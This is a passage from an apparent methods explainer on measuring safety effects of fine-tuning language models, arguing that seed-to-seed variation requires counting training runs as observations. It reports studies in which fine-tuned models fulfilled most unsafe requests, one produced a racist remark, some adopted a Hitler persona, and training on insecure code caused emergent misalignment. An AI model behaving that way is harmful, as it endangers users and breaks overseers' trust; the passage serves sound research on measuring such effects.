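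Every combination of model and dataset fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after fine-tuning, so the direction of the effect is reliable, though its size is less so. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs (passes through the data) fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. At such rates, random variation in the replies to 440 requests has a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points. The rates of five equivalent models would typically span less than 5 points, so the training runs themselves probably differed. A developer who compared two safety methods with one run each could easily mistake a 9-point gap caused by the seed for an improvement.

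Single replies varied much more. Fraser and colleagues print two replies from the same fine-tuned Llama to a request for insults against Asian students, both sampled at temperature 0.7. The model scolded the user in one and called the students "a danger to our nation" in the other. Someone could screenshot either reply and present it as the effect of fine-tuning.

They also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the data from that of the training process. This raised the harmfulness score far less than the datasets' original answers did, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the score was lower than the original model's. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the safety benchmark and the model that scores the replies.

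### One fine-tuned model is a single draw

Two training runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds produce different models with different behavior rates, because LoRA adapters start from partly random weights and the training program shuffles the examples. A fine-tuned model is one draw from the models that the procedure could have produced. Testing with more prompts and replies gives a more precise measurement of that model, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

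Dubiński and colleagues found extreme variation between models trained the same way. They trained GPT-4.1 ten times on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, with a system prompt intended to keep the model from adopting the persona elsewhere. They then asked each model its name 1,000 times under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" Some never said they were Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of replies. A thousand replies are enough to estimate one model's rate to within about 3 points, but they are almost no help in predicting the rate of another model trained by the same procedure. One of the ten runs had failed to suppress the persona even without a system prompt, and the researchers disclosed that they excluded it from this analysis. Someone who had trained only that model would have reported that the method doesn't work.

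Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know if a model is safe to release needs to test that model and can ignore other seeds. But the claim that training on insecure code makes models malicious is about the training procedure, so its sample size is the number of training runs.

A few runs give an imprecise estimate when each run counts as one observation. The three insecure-code runs in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* average 2.9%, and the 95% interval calculated this way extends from below zero to 6.0%, even though each run's rate is based on many answers.

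Testing each run separately for significance can also mislead. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, almost all with two seeds, and sampled three completions for each of 240 prompts. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one, which they call "inconsistent". But for one of those three, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the effects were 1.34 points (p = 0.205) and 2.29 points (p = 0.010) on a 10-point scale. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so chance could easily produce the difference between the seeds, even if the true effect was the same in both runs.

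A better analysis calculates one rate per training run and compares the two groups of rates. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six rates into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in a permutation test is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per condition, it is 2/70, or about 0.03. If the total number of replies is fixed and more training is affordable, it is therefore usually better to train more models and sample fewer replies from each.

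The runs should repeat every random step that the claim covers. Nief and colleagues found that the seed for generating the teacher's numbers explained much more of the variation in subliminal learning than the seed for training did. Training ten students on one set of numbers would have made the effect look more reliable than it is, so they generated six separate datasets for most experiments.
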